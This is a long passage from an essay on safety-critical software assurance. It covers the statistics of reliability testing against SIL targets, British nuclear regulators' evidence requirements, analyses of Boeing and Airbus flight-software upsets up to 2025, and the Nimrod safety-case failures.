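One error in 20.8 years is a rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If every error were a dangerous failure, this fault alone would exceed the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour more than fivefold. If only one error in a hundred were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be about 5 percent of the limit. A wrong timestamp in a diagnostic record may only confuse a maintenance engineer, while a fault that stopped a backup module from taking over could be serious. The slides show that a fault frequent enough to matter at SIL 2 can remain in mature,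 high-quality software, but they do not establish that the modules were unfit for safe use.

Wide use does not guarantee that anyone will find such a fault. If 10,000 modules were in use worldwide, the clock error would occur in one of them about every 18 hours. Operators might overlook it because it did no visible harm, or might see an odd reading and never trace the cause. A low number of reported failures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless someone could have recognised the failures.

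### How long a clean test has to run

Testers usually do not know which fault they are looking for. They want to show that dangerous failures, whatever their cause, occur at less than some target rate *r*. If failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−rt). This probability is lower for a program with a higher failure rate.

To have confidence *C*, the testers need a run so long that a program failing at rate *r* would get through it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

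e^(−rt) = 1 − C, and therefore t = −ln(1 − C)/r.

For 99 percent confidence, −ln(0.01) is 4.605. The test must last about 4.6 times the average interval between failures at the target rate.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Upper limit for | Hours at 95% confidence | Hours at 99% confidence | Duration at 99% with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6 months |
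| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 46 million | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 460 million | 53 years |

A single copy of the program would take about 5,250 years to run for 46 million hours. The 99 percent means that a program with a failure rate at or above the target would have had at least a 99 percent chance of failing during the test, not that this program has a 99 percent chance of being good enough.

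The calculation assumes that test inputs resemble those in real use, that the failure rate stays constant, that testers would recognise any failure, and that they see none. Running a thousand copies provides a thousand times the experience only if their inputs differ. The clock fault shows how easily test inputs can differ from those in real use. If the clock starts from zero when the module is switched on, its lower half first rolls over after 65.5 seconds. Testers who restarted the module every minute could run millions of tests without triggering the error.

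If testers see one failure during the run, they need about 66 million hours, instead of 46 million, to support the same claim for 10⁻⁷. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a different program, and strictly speaking the testers have to start counting hours from zero again.

Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper sceptical of such methods. Part 7 acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

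### Why the highest targets are out of reach

Some targets in aviation are stricter still. In a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

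Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the faults they had already fixed. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate by fitting a curve to the improvement after each repair. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six faults. The fitted curve implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

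Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, much less often than the clock fault does.

Littlewood and Strigini also took a Bayesian approach, which starts with an assessor's beliefs and updates them as evidence arrives. For an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability that a program with *t₀* failure-free hours will run for another *t* hours without failing is

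t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, but needs an even chance of a million more without failure, must essentially believe before testing begins that the program will run that long.

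A development method's good record gives only limited support for such a belief. Suppose each project that uses the method has the same unknown chance of reaching the target, and all *n* projects so far have reached it. Starting again with no prior view, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this is 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the next product misses its target. Even this figure is optimistic for most methods, because nobody has established that their earlier products reached such targets. The same limit applies to what an assessor can infer from conformance, because trust in a standard's methods also has to be based on past products.

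Littlewood and Strigini showed why aviation needs such strict targets. At 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries several critical systems.

Developers have used the limits of testing to defend themselves in court. Ladkin (2016) described the argument in a mailing-list message, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*. The developers had estimated a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and had told the client that nobody could demonstrate the stricter target in the design. They argued that they had done all the law required, because running the software for 45 million hours was not reasonably practicable. Ladkin linked the 45 million hours to a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but at 99 percent confidence they correspond to 10⁻⁷. Demonstrating 10⁻⁶ would take 4.6 million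 hours, which would still be too long for most developers.

This may excuse the developers, but it also gives the client a reason to depend less on the software. Bishop (2016), in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, replied that software need not be extremely reliable at first if something else can prevent disaster when it fails, it has few dangerous faults, and engineers usually fix those they find. Under these conditions, the initial failure rate has little effect on long-term safety.

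### Reasoning about the faults themselves

An assessor can gain more from a clean run by starting with a reason to believe that the program contains no dangerous fault at all. Such a program would never fail dangerously, however long it ran. Let *p* be the assessor's initial probability that this is so, and let *r* be the failure rate if the assessor is wrong. After *t₀* clean hours, the probability of another *t* clean hours is

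[p + (1 − p)e^(−r(t₀ + t))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−rt₀)].

The assessor does not know *r*, but can cautiously use the value that gives the lowest chance of no failure. For a further period as long as the first, that chance is at least 83 percent with a starting belief of 50 percent, and at least 97 percent with a starting belief of 90 percent. For the assessor with no prior view, it was only 50 percent. The chance never falls below *p*, however long the future period.

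Most of the added confidence comes from *p*, so the assessor needs good grounds for its value. An assessor might have given Stroud's modules a high value because of their conformance and years of service, yet the analysts found eight significant issues. Static analysis can provide better grounds because it examines the program itself, and some tools can prove that particular kinds of error are absent. However, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof may contain mistakes and that it applies to a formal description of the product, which may not match the real product.

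Assessors can also reason from the number of faults. Sofia Guerra and Luke Hinde of Adelard explained in *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs* that the average time between failures is at least e*T*/*N*, where *N* is the number of faults, *T* is the time in operation and e is about 2.718. A fault that causes failures often will probably have appeared during *T*, and engineers will have removed it. A very rare fault may remain but would cause few failures. The formula assumes the worst case, in which each of the *N* faults appears about once in *T* hours. With eight faults and a million hours of operation, the average time between failures would be at least about 340,000 hours.

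To use the formula before a product enters service, an assessor must estimate *N* from the development process. In Guerra and Hinde's model, developers introduce faults at some rate per thousand lines of code, and each review or test removes a share of them. If developers introduced ten faults per thousand lines, a review caught 60 percent of them, and tests caught 80 percent of the rest, 0.8 faults per thousand lines would remain. Such a model could supply the link between process and product that Fusani and Lami found missing, but Guerra and Hinde report no evidence that a standard's techniques remove enough faults.

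The model also shows a weakness in the standards. It predicts that a program of 100,000 lines would contain about 100 times as many faults as one of 1,000 lines produced by the same process, but IEC 61508 does not require stronger verification for longer programs at the same SIL.

### Two legs in British nuclear regulation

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not rely on conformance alone. In its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), it asks plant operators for two separate bodies of evidence, which it calls "legs".

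*Production excellence* is a demonstration that the supplier specified, built and tested the system well. Conformance to standards such as IEC 61508 belongs to this leg. *Independent confidence-building* is a thorough examination of the finished system by people outside the supplier's organisation, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. It can include static analysis, further tests and a review of the supplier's tests. Strong evidence in one leg may reduce the amount needed in the other, but both must be sound.

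ONR says that operators should apply the independent measures to the final delivered product, after the supplier has finished its own verification. Under that rule, the main dispute over the C-130J figures would not have arisen. If the measures reveal a significant number of faults, then once these are corrected, the operator must re-examine the production process for similar errors and repeat enough of the independent measures to justify confidence in the corrected system. ONR does not say how many faults are significant, but six race conditions in one product would be a good reason to check how its developers handle shared data in general.

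ONR also limits the reliability that operators may claim. Many nuclear protection systems act only when something goes wrong, so their targets are probabilities of failure on demand. ONR considers 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands, the best that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, although the SIL 4 range in IEC 61508 goes down to 10⁻⁵. For a system built with SIL 2 methods, ONR's initial figure is 10⁻², the least demanding end of the SIL 2 range, and the operator needs a stronger case to reach 10⁻³. Guerra and Hinde report similar caution in experiments where experts reviewed systems assessed at SIL 2 and chose to treat them as SIL 1 because of their uncertainty.

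Statistical testing can support a claim at ONR's limit. The formula for hours also works for demands, and claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. The tests must reflect the real pattern of demands, and each must start with the system in the same state. If every test were short and began at power-up, the tests could miss the clock fault. ONR considers the method suitable only for systems that act on demand, which would exclude software that controls a process continuously.

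Where a plant needs more protection than can be claimed for one computer-based system, ONR expects a second system built from simple hardware. The reactor protection at Sizewell B had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. Its designers typically claimed 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for a simple hardware-based secondary system, then multiplied the two, which is valid only if the systems fail independently.

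It is much harder to argue that two systems fail independently when both are computer-based. Littlewood and Strigini explained that programs written by separate teams still tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A later Bayesian method, published by Littlewood and Povyakalo in 2013, starts from the probability an inspector assigns to two such systems being no more likely to fail together than independent systems would be. ONR cites their work but still regards the question as open.

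### Instruments sold with SIL certificates

Nuclear plants increasingly replace analogue instruments with "smart" ones that contain a microprocessor, such as digital pressure and temperature sensors. Manufacturers mostly design these for general industry. They regard the code as valuable property and sell few units to nuclear customers, so they have little incentive to help with a detailed assessment. A buyer would find it much easier to rely on a SIL certificate.

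British nuclear operators developed their own assessment, Emphasis, for the production excellence leg. It has more than 300 questions derived from IEC 61508, and the manufacturer must support its answers with documents. When an instrument already has an IEC 61508 certificate, Emphasis is in effect a second assessment against the same standard.

The second assessment sometimes gives a less favourable result. Guerra and Hinde report that Adelard found significant weaknesses in the development process of a system certified to SIL 3. They add that manufacturers of certified devices typically describe Adelard's assessment as unusually thorough. Rosemount, an instrument maker, called it "one of the most rigorous and focused audits" it had experienced.

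Guerra and Hinde give several reasons why certificates can mislead. Certification bodies usually summarise their conclusions in reports without showing how the assessors reached them, and they interpret the requirements differently from one another. A certificate may also depend on assumptions that do not hold in the buyer's plant. For instance, the assessors may have treated switching off as the safe response to a fault, which would be wrong for equipment that must keep a reactor cool.

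Other certified products have done well when assessed. *Emphasis Class 1 and Class 2 Assessment of Rosemount Pressure and Temperature* (Saopraseuth, Wienhold and colleagues, 2019) describes assessments of a pressure transmitter at SIL 3 and a temperature transmitter at SIL 2. Customers had installed about eight million of the pressure transmitters and 1.5 million of the temperature transmitters, and the product lines already had several certifications. Emerson, Rosemount's parent company, supplied more than 150 documents for each product. Saopraseuth and colleagues found the assessment more thorough than other audits and concluded that Emerson worked rigorously enough to meet the most stringent requirements.

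These accounts come from interested parties, since Adelard sells assessments and Emerson sells transmitters. Guerra and Hinde's example is anonymous and concerns weaknesses in a process, which may or may not have left dangerous faults in the product. It shows that a product can have a SIL 3 certificate despite serious gaps in the evidence, but not how often this happens. An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that few instrument suppliers could demonstrate compliance with the life-cycle requirements of IEC 61508, but it referred to suppliers in general, not those with certificates.

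ONR allows certificates a limited role. Parkes (2022), presenting *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* on ONR's behalf, said that information from an accredited test house may support either leg for components with low safety requirements. The operator must still examine the underlying evidence, look for restrictions on the device's use and check that the assessment applies to the intended application. For the two more demanding of its three safety classes, ONR starts from the expectation that independent analysts will examine the source code, as they did with Stroud's modules.

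## Airliner software in service: what the safety record shows

Airliners provide the best field evidence that a software safety standard works. They fly millions of hours a year, and investigators examine their serious accidents in public. Daniels (2014) noted in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service worldwide and that nobody had ascribed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. He called this comforting and surprising.

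In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, describes how software has prevented crashes, a benefit that a count of failures leaves out. Crews used to fly sound aircraft into the ground because they had lost track of where they were, and Rushby writes that such crashes caused half of all deaths in aviation until warning systems that only software makes possible largely ended them.

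### What counts as a software failure

Whether Daniels's statement is true depends on what "software failure" means. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 destroyed aircraft in passenger service. In each, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so the statement is still true if software fails only when it departs from its requirements.

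By Rushby's definition, however, MCAS failed, and Daniels's statement is out of date. Rushby distinguishes correct software from *perfect* software, which never causes a safety failure no matter how long it runs. Perfection depends on what the requirements should have been, and people judge failures in service by the same standard.

The narrow definition is a fair test of DO-178B because the standard takes the system's requirements as given. A passenger deciding whether to board needs the wider definition. After the 737 MAX accidents, the record still supported the claim that airliner software is programmed correctly to its requirements, but it no longer supported the claim that the software is fit for safe use.

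In 2014, Daniels reported that in most of the incidents in a list compiled by Ladkin, the software had correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen circumstance. His example was the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Rushby went further and attributed essentially all failures of flight software to poor requirements and none to programming errors.

### Perth, 2005: a failed sensor returns to use

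On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth when its displays showed it nearing its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the software in a unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit contains six accelerometers and can keep working when some of them fail. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives the sequence:

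1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began producing false high readings. The software stopped using it.
2. Each time someone switched the aircraft's power off and on, the unit restarted. A maintenance computer had stored a record of the failure, but the unit's start-up software did not check it.
3. On the day of the upset, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it and began using accelerometer 5 again.

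The fault was in every version of the software, but in version 3 other functions happened to suppress it. Version 4, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make the units easier to repair, which exposed the fault again. On four occasions, two accelerometers had failed in other units of this type. Those failures caused no false output because a failed accelerometer usually reads zero.

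The developers had worked to DO-178A and had anticipated many of the changes in the next edition, DO-178B. They tested the software against its specified requirements, but no test combined a failure with high readings, a restart and a second failure.

It is hard to say whether this software was correct. The designers intended the unit to use data only from working sensors, and the software broke that rule but passed the tests based on its more detailed requirements. Rushby suspected that the weak point in aviation is between these two levels, where engineers turn system requirements into software requirements, and the Perth fault fits that description.

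A function in the flight control computer made the upset less severe. Boeing had added it to moderate false readings from the unit, and kept it even after analysis and testing indicated that such readings could not occur and engineers judged the function unnecessary.

### Qantas, 2008: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

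Three units on the A330 each measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers normally averaged the first two values and used the third as a check. If either of the first two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with single false readings, but not with several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. On this flight, one unit had begun sending spikes, probably because it was labeling the value of one measurement as another.

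Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the design in 1991 and 1992 without finding the weakness. Even so, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the aircraft was within the certification limits. The upset was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, and investigators classed its effect as "hazardous" because a worse outcome was very unlikely. One event in 28 million hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the 10⁻⁷ per hour that Rushby gives as the permitted rate for a hazardous failure.

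A single event supports only a rough estimate. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, above the limit. But the ATSB's point matters when judging fitness, because certification permits a small risk of serious harm. One accident therefore does not by itself prove that an aircraft was unfit.

Neither upset is a clean test of DO-178B, which appeared in December 1992, after work on both systems had begun. The good record is not a clean test either, because many of the 22,000 jets in Daniels's count were also of older design.

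### JetBlue, 2025: a recent update

The latest upset involved a recent software version. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, the event lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

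JetBlue's technicians suspected one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers move the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. The airline replaced the second ELAC after studying the flight data, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

Airbus then tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. On 28 November it told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that Airbus publicly blamed "intense solar radiation" for possible corruption of flight control data. Earlier software versions did not have the vulnerability, according to the aviation news site AeroMorning. Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of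 control in flight, according to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

European and US regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, usually by returning to the previous software version, L103+. The regulators feared a much worse event than the one over the Gulf. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warns that an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure and prevent continued safe flight and landing, an outcome that aviation rules class as catastrophic.

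About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the change. By Monday 1 December, fewer than 100 were still waiting for it, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The FAA estimated that about 550 US aircraft were affected and that each would need three hours of work. Kammel and Philip's unnamed sources said that about 1,000 older jets worldwide would need new hardware.

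### What remains unproven about the JetBlue upset

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary report in January 2026 that describes the design of the ELAC software only as a possible contributing factor. The report's text is reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), an entry in an independent database. The investigation was still open when Daniels wrote about it in May 2026. In July, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which also describes the malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation.

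The case for radiation is that Airbus ruled out every other scenario it had considered, according to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's space-weather centre. The remaining scenario was a *single event upset*, in which one high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, inside a chip. The conclusion could be wrong if Airbus did not consider the true cause. Direct proof may never appear, because such an upset changes data without permanently damaging the chip.

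A solar cause is also doubtful. SIDC found no solar proton event in progress that day and considered a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, took the same view in *Struck by a cosmic ray*, an article on Space.com. If only solar storms could trigger the fault, airlines could watch for them, but cosmic rays reach aircraft every day.

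According to the French notice, the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another, but nobody has publicly explained how the switch relates to the corrupted data. It is also unclear who is responsible for the software. Thales makes the computers, but *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Ladkin, 2025) relays a Reuters report in which Thales said it was not responsible for the software for the function in question.

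### Standards and guidance on radiation

Bit flips in aircraft memory are a familiar hazard. They peaked at about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte during a solar storm on 11 November 2025, when radiation at cruising altitude reached nearly ten times its normal level, according to figures that SIDC took from the University of Surrey. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate would be about six per hour per gigabyte.

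Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, described the usual defences. The most important is to have several computers perform the same calculation and compare results, so that the correct results outvote a corrupted one. Many airliners also use memory that detects and corrects errors, but this does not protect data inside the processor. Software can also protect data. When Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear system, EASA required such protection, and the developers kept three copies of every critical value. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from the others.

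Daniels listed several documents that cover the problem. EASA has a safety bulletin and a 2018 certification memorandum, and the FAA published a report on protective techniques in 2016. DO-248C, which explains DO-178C, includes a discussion paper that recommends defences such as voting, stored checksums and triple copies of critical values.

With no detailed account from Airbus, Daniels could only guess at the cause. He suspected that L104 had added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that the software itself had too little protection. If so, the developers either did not apply existing guidance to the new function or misjudged what they had changed, whereas the circumstance at Warsaw was unforeseen. Ordinary requirements-based tests would probably have missed the mistake unless testers had deliberately corrupted data while the program ran.

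Ladkin thought people were astonished that engineers had a sound design, developed it further and got it wrong, which he said is not how industrial progress usually works. But the Perth software had a similar history, since version 4 exposed a fault that version 3 had suppressed. In both cases regulators dealt with the danger by sending airlines back to an older version. A clean record for one version is therefore limited evidence that the next is safe, even when the same company develops both to the same standard.

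### How low a failure rate the record supports

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Regulators usually express this as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For software, DO-178B instead sets objectives: 66 for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Rushby asked how meeting more objectives about correctness could make failures rarer.

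His answer uses the chance that a program is imperfect:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first term, the probability of imperfection, to 1. They rely on testing to keep the second term, the probability that imperfect software fails, low. Aircraft regulators instead set the second term to 1 by assuming that imperfect software will fail, and rely on the development process to keep the first term low. On that view, each additional certification objective makes the program slightly more likely to be perfect.

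If the record showed a failure rate below 10⁻⁹, the formula would imply that fewer than one Level A program in a billion was imperfect. Rushby did not believe this. The software in the known incidents had run for far less than a billion hours, so he thought the real failure rate might be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He also noted that manufacturers test complete aircraft heavily, though developers claim no credit for this under DO-178B. That testing might keep the second term below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴.

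Rushby offered this as a sketch, and it does not carefully distinguish failures per hour from failures per demand. Even an estimate of one imperfect program in 10,000 may be optimistic. At that rate, about 20,000 programs would include two flawed ones like those behind the Perth and Qantas upsets, and airliners probably do not have that many programs at the highest level.

### Other explanations for a good record

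Manufacturers have followed the standard and few people have died because of software, but this does not by itself show that the standard works, because nearly all airliner manufacturers follow it and there is no comparable group that did not. Comparing defect rates across software levels would help, but nobody has published reliable rates for each level, and the C-130J figures cannot substitute for them. Other features of aviation could explain much of the safety record.

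Rushby thought the standard seemed effective, probably because its requirements draw on sound experience and people apply them diligently. He also credited conditions outside the standard. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Airbus and Boeing have traditionally worked closely with their suppliers, so problems between systems are less likely to go unnoticed. New generations of aircraft appear only every 10 or 20 years and closely resemble the old ones, so a slowly changing standard can keep up.

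Careful engineers could produce both conformance and safety. Boeing, for example, went beyond the requirements it had identified when it kept a protection it considered unnecessary.

The people and systems around faulty software can also prevent an accident, and manufacturers can correct a fault before it causes a worse one.

| Upset | What limited the harm | How the manufacturer corrected the fault |
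|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777, 2005 | The retained protection and a captain who flew by hand | Return to an older version, which regulators ordered after 28 days |
| Airbus A330, 2008 | A pitch-down command lasting less than two seconds | New crew procedures, then a redesigned algorithm |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | An autopilot that corrected the path within about five seconds | Return to an older version, which regulators ordered after 29 days |

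Daniels worried that aviation had relied on automation less than people supposed. Pilots had been able to take over when automation failed, as at Perth, but he saw growing evidence that crews were becoming less able to cope, and cited the losses of Colgan Air Flight 3407 and Air France Flight 447. If pilots' skills have been compensating for software faults, the safety record could worsen even if the software stays the same.

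The effect of fast correction is harder to separate from the effect of the standard. Without the version control and traceability that DO-178B requires, Airbus would have found it much harder to identify the affected aircraft and return them to a known version within days. Conformance therefore accounts for part of the benefit of learning from incidents, although investigators, regulators and airlines also have to act.

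The kinds of fault found in service are better evidence for DO-178B than the absence of crashes. Daniels found very few incidents in which software had failed to meet its requirements, and preventing such failures is the standard's main purpose. Good pilots and quick repairs reduce the harm from both coding faults and requirements faults, so they would not explain why coding faults are so rare, though careful programmers might. The pattern would also be weaker evidence for the standard if requirements faults dominate in industries that do not use it, as some of the evidence cited by Graydon and Holloway suggests. It is still reasonable to credit DO-178B with some of the rarity of coding faults, but the faults found in service give no reason to rely on it to prevent requirements faults.

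### Outsourcing and the limits of experience

The uncertainty matters most when the industry changes. Daniels warned that companies trying to cut costs might drop an objective that seemed useless but was essential. Rushby worried more about the unwritten part of the system. By 2011, manufacturers had moved much of their software work to companies in developing countries that he thought had no tradition of safety culture. The engineers who checked the work for the FAA were more often outside consultants, who might know less about the product than a supplier's own staff. Aircraft manufacturers were also supervising their subcontractors less closely than before.

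A new supplier could meet the same objectives and produce the same kinds of documents without the experience that had made them reliable. Rushby gave no accident data showing that this had happened, and neither the Perth nor the Qantas investigation blamed outsourcing. He was predicting what might happen if the safety record credited to the standard was partly due to developers' habits.

Past experience also becomes less useful as software grows. Rushby cited a trend of flight software doubling in size every two years. If the number of faults per line stays the same, the number of faults doubles too, and those faults have more ways to interact when systems share computers. New software can still improve safety overall if it replaces something worse, as the ground warning systems did.

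Rushby had argued in his 2007 slides, *Scientific Certification*, that a certification regime should be effective because of its explicit requirements. In his later paper, he proposed putting more of the argument in writing by explaining the purpose of each objective and how the required evidence supports the aircraft's safety. He also wanted certifiers to use automated tools to examine the requirements and finished software directly, so they would depend less on a supplier's culture. To guard against requirements that engineers still get wrong, he suggested a simple independent monitor that checks the aircraft's safety rules in flight and signals other systems to ignore a computer that breaks them.

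## Safety documents accepted on paper: the Nimrod aircraft and the Cambrian railway

Developers demonstrate conformance largely with documents such as hazard analyses, specifications, test reports and review records. When they issue these documents late, "to show to inspectors", instead of using them as inputs to the next stage, the result is what Fusani and Lami called "more clerical-like than substantial conformance". They noted that this sometimes also raised costs.

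If analysts list a machine's hazards before anyone designs it, the designers can add an interlock or remove a hazard altogether. Once the machine is finished, analysts can only describe the existing design, and any new hazard they discover means an expensive change. An assessor who receives the list at the end of the project may not be able to tell when it was written.

Assessors' differing readings of the standards add to the uncertainty. Fusani and Lami listed six problems that they had met during assessments.

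| Problem | Consequence or risk |
|---|---|
| EN 50128 gave too little guidance on management (one cause among several) | An important European train project failed, with a large financial loss |
| Parties disagreed about how to use Part 3 of IEC 61508 | A large control project for critical infrastructure stalled |
| Parts of the new EN 50126 risked contradicting one another | Work on the standard fell behind, and conformance became harder to demonstrate |
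| People read "SIL 0" differently | Developers treated safety-related software as a matter of quality |
| A vendor changed a draft standard without proper control | Parts of the change might escape discussion |
| The software part of ISO 26262 had ambiguities and gaps | Findings of conformance might vary widely |

The entries are vague for confidentiality reasons, so nobody can check them or judge how common such problems are. The table also doesn't support the claims about late documents and differing assessors, because none of its six examples describes a document written late or compares two assessors' findings on the same product. Better evidence comes from two official inquiries whose investigators could read the safety documents and question the people who had approved them.

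### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped into a bay beside one of the tanks, where a hot-air duct ignited it. Software did not cause the accident, but the accident is relevant to software because the Nimrod had a safety case, as much safety-critical software does, and several organisations had accepted that safety case without testing it.

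Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister specialising in aviation, led the official inquiry. Its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In the executive summary, which the training company Parallel Project Training has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design changes. Hawker Siddeley fitted the first hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling.

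Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence (MoD) team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, whose specialists had advised the MoD on the Hercules, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The hazard that probably destroyed XV230, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not disclosed how much work remained.

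The others could have found out by reading the reports. The MoD team gave the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, did not read the reports carefully and did not follow its own safety management plan. When it then had to "sentence" the outstanding hazards, as Stroud's analysts did with their tool's findings, it classed the duct fire as "Tolerable". QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting. It later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

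According to Haddon-Cave, most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He thought this assumption had undermined the whole exercise.

Thirty years of flying was weaker field evidence of the Nimrod's safety than people thought, because the permanent refuelling system had been in use for only about half of that time. Ducts and fuel seals can also deteriorate with age, so an early record is a poor guide to later risk. In November 2004, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to reopen a hazard they had just classed as tolerable.

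Pressure on the ministry made the problem worse. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 percent in five years while repeatedly reorganising, and it relied increasingly on outside companies. Haddon-Cave accused the ministry's team of having "outsourced its thinking".

BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This doubt was reasonable about the source of the fuel, because most of the wreckage disappeared and the coroner reached a different view. However, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct had ignited the fuel, and he based his criticisms of the safety case on the reports and meetings, not on the wreckage.

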